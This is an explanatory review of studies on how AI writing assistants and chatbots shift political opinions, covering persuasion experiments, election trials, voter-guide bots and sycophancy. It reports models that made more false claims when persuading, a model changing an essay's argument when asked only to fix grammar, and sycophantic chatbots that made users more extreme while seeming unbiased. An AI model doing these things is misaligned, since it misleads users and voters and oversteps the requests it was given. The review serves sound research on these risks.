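In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues used Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek with default settings rather than deliberately slanted assistants. They asked 1,501 UK adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. One of the models then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

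Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written rated writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped, and rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident. The assistants had no hidden political instructions. The researchers didn't survey the writers' attitudes afterwards, so the study shows that default assistants change how opinions come across, but it doesn't show whether the writers' own opinions became stronger.

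Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the model. The two findings may be compatible, because Röttger and colleagues gave the AI the writer's position to express, while someone who hands over the whole essay may get a neutral one. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model, and people who don't care much about a question are probably more willing to let a model answer it.

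A language model asked to correct only grammar can also change a writer's argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave language models 86 student essays written before ChatGPT. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America perhaps wasn't ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

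Such changes matter for a whole population only if they have a net direction. To look for consistent slants, researchers built *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million writing requests on 212 political issues, from real conversations. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had models improve people's posts on topics such as feminism and measured how the opinions in the posts changed. The changes didn't match the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so asking a model for its opinion may not reveal how it will edit someone else's. The changes were largely similar across models from different companies, which makes it less likely that competing products would cancel each other out.

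The text can also influence people who never used the assistant. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 7,996 readers and measured their agreement before and after. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than unaided ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed little. The effect per paragraph is small and pushes readers towards whatever each writer argued, so it would move the national average only if one side used AI more or the assistants leaned one way.

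### Do warnings help?

Most people don't notice a slanted assistant. About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's slant noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose views opposed it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected a warning to help. In their second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after, and neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but a warning clearly isn't a dependable fix. This may be because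 people who judge every suggestion for themselves believe they have already filtered out the bias.

Röttger and colleagues saw the same with commercial assistants. In a new group of 669 writers, they told some that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers were no more likely than the others to edit the AI's text or to prefer their own.

More specific interventions have changed how much AI text people use. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed participants a chart of the assistant's supposed values before they wrote about topics such as a favourite food or holiday. Across 149 people in India and the United States, the chart cut the AI-written share of their essays by an average of 20%. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) required students to justify in writing each suggestion they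 adopted, which made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some treated the justification as a formality.

Neither study measured political attitudes. Using less AI text may not protect people's opinions, because attitudes shifted even among participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, but these experiments did not test whether this prevents such shifts.

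Companies could instead change the assistant. Röttger and colleagues had a model produce several drafts and automatically picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration of writers' opinions by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The less exaggerated drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident, qualities they had liked.

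## How far can a chatbot that is trying to persuade move political opinions?

When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for one side of a political issue, a conversation of under ten minutes moves people by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The shift is much smaller for US presidential candidates, whom most people have already made up their minds about. About a third to two-fifths of the effect remains after roughly a month. These effects are large by the standards of political campaigning, but researchers paid the participants to have the conversations.

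### Conversations on 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 separate individuals.

Participants first rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three statements about an issue and explained their view in their own words. The chatbot then argued for a position the researchers had chosen from a politically balanced set. Participants had to complete at least two turns and could take up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. They then rated the same statements again. A control group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

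Across all versions of the chatbot, that gap averaged 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. These are points on the rating scale, not shares of people who changed sides, although the researchers call them percentage points.

The conversation itself accounted for only part of this effect. Some participants only read a 200-word message from the same model. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9, compared with 10.5. The short message therefore produced about two-thirds of the effect. Some of the remaining third may come from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth, because a nine-minute conversation contains much more material than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found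 that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Because the researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, they could estimate how much each one contributed.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
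|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 7.3 | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

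Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same training in conversation. Among AI companies' finished products, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, probably because each company trains its models differently in the later stages. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, although they are thought to be the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

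For a 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. The small model then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same with a downloaded model, and no AI company could stop it.

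Training for persuasion raised the effect by 51% in the best case, which is the headline figure. Choosing among possible replies raised it by an average of about 32% for the open models and 6% for the commercial ones.

Personal data helped surprisingly little, given the worry about it since the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy claimed to target voters with data from Facebook. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons, and in some cases details such as age, party and education. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its generic ones. The larger study was big enough to detect a benefit, though a small one. Personalisation may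 add little if everyone responds to roughly the same arguments.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing had both worked for human campaigners, but here they did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

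The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. Stronger support comes from the study as a whole, where changes to the model, the training or the instructions that increased persuasion generally increased the number of claims too.

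Instructions to use facts often made the models' claims less accurate. A language model with web search rated each of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

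The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations in which they predicted the most persuasion, given the model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

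Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in a highly persuasive one.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, though the evidence is thin. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. For a given total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones also wasn't associated with more persuasion. The false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence.

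The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also isn't inevitable. Training the open models on successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. But a campaign that cared only about persuasion would have little reason to choose that method over selecting the most persuasive reply, which was more effective but made claims slightly less accurate.

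### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have rarely thought about than about whom to vote for. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the US presidential experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued politely for one of the two.

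The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a shift of nearly four points as considerably larger than what video advertisements usually achieve. Over all participants, the effect was smaller:

| Contest | Participants in the experiment | Gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots (points) |
|---|---|---|
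| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 |

These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points in the UK, because the UK figure compares a chatbot with no persuasion, whereas Lin and colleagues' figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. If the two sides in Canada were equally persuasive, each moved the average participant by only about 5 points. The chatbots also moved supporters of the other candidate much more than people who already agreed, so the figures depend on which group one reports.

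Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effect was small because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Most voters had probably heard less about psychedelics policy. This explanation fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that writing assistants had more influence on people who knew less about the subject.

The ballot experiment also gives some idea of how far an effect spreads to related questions. In the middle group of 193 people, the gap was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 points on legalising drugs as a whole, and 2.6 points on cannabis, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbots moved opinions on closely related questions, but the effect weakened quickly as the questions became less related, so these results do not show that the chatbots changed anyone's broader values.

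In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to argue without facts, which reduced the gap from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Telling chatbots in Poland not to tailor their arguments made no detectable difference. These results agree with the UK findings on facts and personal data.

In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee raised a good objection to the test of the fact-free chatbot. Its instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, which may have made it worse at arguing in general. The experiment shows that these instructions made the chatbots less persuasive, but not that the missing facts were the only reason.

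These chatbots also made inaccurate claims, and in all three countries those arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more of them, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the truth. A biased fact-checker could produce this result, but the researchers checked the ratings against those of a politically balanced group of people. The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive, which is further evidence that falsehoods don't drive the persuasive effect.

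### Newer models against campaign videos

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbot results come from different people, questions and elections, so comparing them directly with that figure, which makes AI look far more powerful than existing campaigns, can mislead. A fairer comparison tests chatbots and advertising in the same experiment.

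In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a human advocate for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. A 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour rather than points on an agreement scale, so they can't be compared with the UK figures either.

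On a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 percentage points. A software fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points.

The chatbots had more time to make their case. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take two or three minutes to read. The experiment therefore compares two things a campaign could buy, and it doesn't show that AI argues better than a person given the same opportunity. The earlier comparison with professional canvassers, who also persuaded people through typed conversation, is better evidence on that question.

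In November 2025 the researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. After subtracting movement in the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side of the issue, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The models ranked in the same order on both issues, but the margins of error are wide when the issues are combined. The gap between Claude and Grok is clearest on the minimum wage, where their effects were 16.7 and 10.7 points.

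The chatbots moved people more when arguing for the liberal position than for the conservative one. This may be because of who heard the arguments, rather than because AI is better at liberal ones. The people who heard liberal arguments had started out opposed to the policy, and they may have been more open to persuasion on these two issues.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' advantage over the videos to progress in AI, because an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference with an older version of Claude. That may be right, but general ability can't be the only factor, because Grok 4 came last on both issues despite strong results on academic tests. Later-stage training is another plausible factor, since the two versions of GPT-4o had very different results.

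Results from newer models suggest that using more facts makes some chatbots more persuasive, but not all. Chen and colleagues reused the exact instruction that had worked best in the UK, and it gave no overall advantage in their August experiment. In November, the corresponding instruction to use information raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also rated the conversations for ten kinds of argument. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with persuasion, while urging the user to take some action had the strongest. The causation may run the other way in this last result, since a chatbot could be more inclined to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

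In the August experiment, all the chatbots argued for the side they were assigned. In November, the researchers recorded a single refusal, by Claude, which set out both sides instead. A company's promise of political neutrality evidently doesn't prevent other people from instructing its models to campaign.

### What is left after a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. An initial effect of 9 points would therefore shrink to between 3 and 4. Lin and colleagues found that about 34% of the US effect remained after 41 days, which would reduce a gap of 2.9 points to about 1.

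A single conversation seems to have still been influencing at least some participants at the second measurement. If their survey answers had reflected only arguments that were fresh in their minds, as Zaller and Feldman's theory might suggest, almost none of the effect should have lasted that long. But most of the effect had disappeared, and two measurements can't show whether it had levelled off or was still falling. The participants also had only one such conversation, whereas someone who uses a persuasive chatbot every week might have the effect renewed, or might get tired of it.

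Effects on how people feel about the other side may be shorter-lived. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement over issues. They scored it as the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other.

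People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them ended up 5.3 points less polarised than people who talked to an ally who agreed. An ally who disagreed also reduced polarisation, by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people feel less warmly towards their own party. None of these conversations detectably changed people's views on the issue itself.

At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered a second survey, and the differences in affective polarisation were no longer detectable. The only remaining effect on the main measures was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw a bigger gap between their own position and their party's.

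The results may differ from those of the persuasion experiments partly because those chatbots supplied arguments that people could remember and reuse. A month of political news easily outweighs a pleasant conversation with one supposed Republican. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of study also differ in their comparison groups and outcomes. Still, the claim that chatbots can calm political hostility needs support from a follow-up.

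### Would this happen outside a paid survey?

The most serious doubt is whether a chatbot could get voters' attention outside a study. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, participants could have left after two turns and still received their fixed fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that the conversations held their interest. But unlike most voters, they had already agreed to take part in a study and set aside the time. Lin and colleagues accept that a real campaign would find it a major challenge to get people to engage, particularly the other side's supporters, who moved the most. Many people may be unwilling to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all, which would limit its national effect however persuasive it is.

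The participants weren't a random sample of the public either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that reweighting their results to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed them. But weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone sign up for online studies. The researchers are more confident that their comparisons between chatbots would hold elsewhere than that the effects would be the same size.

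Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, and it would soon have been obvious that it was taking a side. It's unclear whether this made the effects larger or smaller. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may resist more, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might have done better. But people who think of AI as neutral might trust it more than they would a party worker. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among participants who trusted AI more, though the chatbots also shifted the opinions of those who trusted it little.

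Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Someone who has just heard nine minutes of argument for a policy may feel it would be rude not to change their answer, and a survey taken straight afterwards can't rule this out. But politeness doesn't explain very well why some chatbots changed people's opinions considerably more than others, since the chatbot's aim was equally plain whether it told stories or cited evidence. It also doesn't easily explain why a third of the effect remained a month later, unless people remembered their answers and wanted to be consistent.

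Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up as an unrelated study, so participants had less reason to give the answers the original researchers might want. By then, the effects had mostly disappeared. Either they had faded, or some of the first answers had been polite rather than sincere. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

A shift on a survey's preference scale may not change anyone's vote. One of Lin and colleagues' referees pointed out that a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 still votes for Trump. The researchers replied that people's stated votes had changed as well. In the US, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre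 Poilievre. The US chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points among supporters of the candidate they promoted.

These are still only stated intentions. Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the experiment before election day to avoid affecting the election. That was surely the right decision, but it means the study can't show whether anyone voted differently.

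The petition experiments are the best available evidence on real behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues counted someone as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation, which is a lot to do just to please a researcher. The control group also talked to an AI, but about something non-political, so the novelty of chatting can't explain the difference between the groups. In the first experiment, persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and increased donations from a bonus payment by an average of 8 pence.

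So conversations with AI can change what people do, at least when the action takes a minute or two and can be done on the next screen. But voting usually means remembering on the day and going to a polling place, after weeks of hearing from many other sources.

In these experiments, a chatbot's effect on attitudes also predicted its effect on signing poorly, and the use of facts seems to be part of the reason. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The chatbots that people said they learned the most from were no better at getting them to sign.

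## Do chatbots shift opinions when nobody asks them to persuade?

Ordinary chatbot answers can shift political opinions, but researchers have found only small shifts so far. In one experiment, GPT-4o's summaries of little-known historical events left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. In another, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up with much the same views as people who used a search engine. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could push people further apart instead of moving everyone the same way, but there is little evidence that ordinary chatbots have this polarizing effect.

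### History from GPT-4o and from Wikipedia

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's slant influences people who only want facts. Its 1,912 US participants each read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

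Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and others read a default version by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read versions that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

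| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. On a 100-point scale, the default summaries' effect would be 2.5 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade.

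The evidence for the default effect is weaker than the table suggests. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, they couldn't detect it in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. If the overall effect is real, at least one group must have moved. The effect was probably too small to detect in only part of the sample, but the result needs repeating. The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, possibly because the instruction conflicted with the model's leaning and produced less convincing text.

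The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show how far either text moved people from where they started. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4o's account was the slanted one, since Wikipedia's may have been slanted. The comparison is still useful for thinking about a whole population, because someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike might otherwise have looked it up on Wikipedia.

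The researchers also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even with simpler instructions. It is unclear whether those summaries would change anyone's mind. The researchers had deliberately picked events that few people know about. Karell, quoted in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), was a little surprised to find any effect, and thinks there would probably have been none for the September 11 attacks or the 2021 US Capitol riot. Karell also suggests that small effects could accumulate over many uses, but the study couldn't test this because participants read only two summaries in one sitting.

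People can come across a slanted AI summary without opening a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms. Compared with pages that had no summary, those stressing benefits made attitudes more favorable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those stressing harms made them less favorable by 0.27. Summaries about harms also shifted support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but those about benefits had no detectable effect. The researchers chose the slant, so the study shows what a one-sided summary could do, but not whether Google's summaries are one-sided.

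### Chatbots compared with search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report that the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 people in the four days after the July 2024 general election. In the previous four weeks, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

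The researchers describe this information as relevant to people's electoral choice, but the question covered UK current affairs in general, so some of the 13% may not have asked anything relevant to their vote. When the same survey asked people which sources from a list they had used to find out about politics, only 9% chose chatbots, while 54% chose television.

Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 47% said it had influenced their perspective, and 63% of those said the influence was in a liberal direction. These self-reports are weak evidence, because most users of slanted writing assistants don't notice the slant.

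The researchers therefore ran a randomised trial with 1,147 UK participants. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using a search engine or one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. Before and after doing the research, participants rated their agreement with 16 factual statements, half of them false, and with progressive and conservative opinions on all four topics. Changes in each person's answers on the two topics they didn't research served as a baseline.

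Doing research made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Trust in institutions, experts and the media also changed in much the same way in both groups.

After researching a topic, both the chatbot users and the search group agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. Both groups shifted to the left, so the cause was presumably something in the material that both found. Without the search group for comparison, researchers might well have attributed the shift to the chatbots.

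However, the trial doesn't show that chatbots and search have the same effect on political opinions. On the scale of the trial's statistical model, doing research shifted opinions by 0.23, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so the true difference could be more than half the size of the shift. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides.

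Chatbot users also finished their research in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the search group. If chatbots make research easier, people may do more of it, which could shift opinion further across a country even if each chatbot question had the same effect as a search.

In a follow-up with 1,711 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs detectably more than ordinary GPT-4o did. The much larger persuasion experiments measured something different, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this one. In the follow-up, the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the agreeable one sided with each user. The reported analysis compared average belief in true and false statements without separating people by which side the chatbot had taken, so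 movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The measure of extremism had a similar problem. It counted people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would miss someone who went from mild to strong support for a policy. Neither result is good evidence that agreeable chatbots leave people's views unchanged.

The comparison with search is also dated. Unlike newer chatbots, the ones in the trial could not search the web, and people who use a search engine today often read an AI summary too.

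### Chatbots that answer from a voter guide

Some researchers have built chatbots to inform voters. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the language model answers from them. This gives the model less influence over which facts the answer includes.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) tested a chatbot before California's November 2024 referendums. It answered questions using the state's official voter guide, which contains impartial analysis and arguments from both campaigns. The researchers assigned 1,463 voters to use either the chatbot or the guide itself while taking a quiz on one of three measures: raising the minimum wage, letting cities expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

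BallotBot made no difference on basic questions, but it raised the share of correct answers from 76% to 89% on questions whose answers came later in the guide. It also roughly halved how often people were highly confident of a wrong answer. Its users were also more curious. At the end of the survey, 12% of them clicked through to information about another measure, compared with 7% of those with the guide.

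A week later, participants took another quiz without either source, and the two groups did equally well. BallotBot apparently helped people find answers more than remember them.

After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. The researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Turnout had little room to increase, since 93% of the control group said they had voted for president. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to vote yes on the minimum wage and 9 points more likely on both rent control and criminal penalties, but each estimate is based on fewer than 270 voters and has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points.

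The trial could therefore have missed an effect big enough to decide a close referendum, such as the minimum wage measure, which lost by 51% to 49%. Even if the 9-point differences were real, they wouldn't suggest a consistent political slant, since the left generally favours rent control and the right generally favours tougher sentencing.

A second trial tested a chatbot that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of US elections. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, where the control group used whatever source of election information they preferred. The chatbot's users reported a stronger intention to vote, and their chosen candidates matched their policy views more closely. They also felt more warmly towards the other party's supporters, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded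 AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). The added warmth may not last, because Kim and colleagues could no longer detect the effects they had found on party hostility after four weeks.

The closer match between voters and candidates affects how to interpret the other trials, because a neutral guide could change votes in both directions without changing either party's average support.

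Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues built a third chatbot, which explained US parties' positions on the issues each user cared about. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who didn't identify with a party. Macdonald (2026) reports that it improved knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on issues participants cared about and 4 points on others. It had little effect on party preference or voting intention. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the research, also found weaker effects on votes and views of the parties than on knowledge.

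Sevi suggests that US politics is so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even once they understand its positions. She plans to use the chatbot in Canadian high schools, where she thinks it might affect party identification more. Another possibility is that the chatbot changed some preferences, but in directions that cancelled out.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

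Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they already lean, whereas a slanted one pushes everyone in roughly the same direction.

Suppose 60 people rate a policy 70 out of 100 and 40 people rate it 30, for an average of 54. If a chatbot moves each person's rating 5 points further from 50, the average rises by only 1 point, but the gap between the two groups grows from 40 points to 50.

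Sycophancy can also weaken a slant. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Democratic or Republican voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. With no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. Conservatives whose views ChatGPT has inferred may therefore get less left-leaning answers, which fits the small effect of memory in the Princeton audit.

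The most direct test on political attitudes is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the person's views, told another to question them, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

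Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Yet participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased, while they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested two features of sycophantic chatbots separately. Some versions gave facts that supported the person's view, and others just expressed approval. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, whereas the approval made conversations more enjoyable. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots generally moved people more when they made more factual claims. The result also means that a chatbot could stop flattering people and still make their views more extreme.

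These effects came from chatbots that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the versions without such instructions had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

Their own experiment suggests that ordinary sycophancy can even occur alongside convergence. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot whose instructions imitated the style of consumer products.

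The chatbot was sycophantic, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, it reduced the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. The researchers had asked 249 academics to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough useful information to outweigh its sycophancy. Even a reply that mostly agrees with you may mention something you hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were also more accurate. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, it narrowed their differences less, but it still didn't leave them detectably further apart than deciding alone did.

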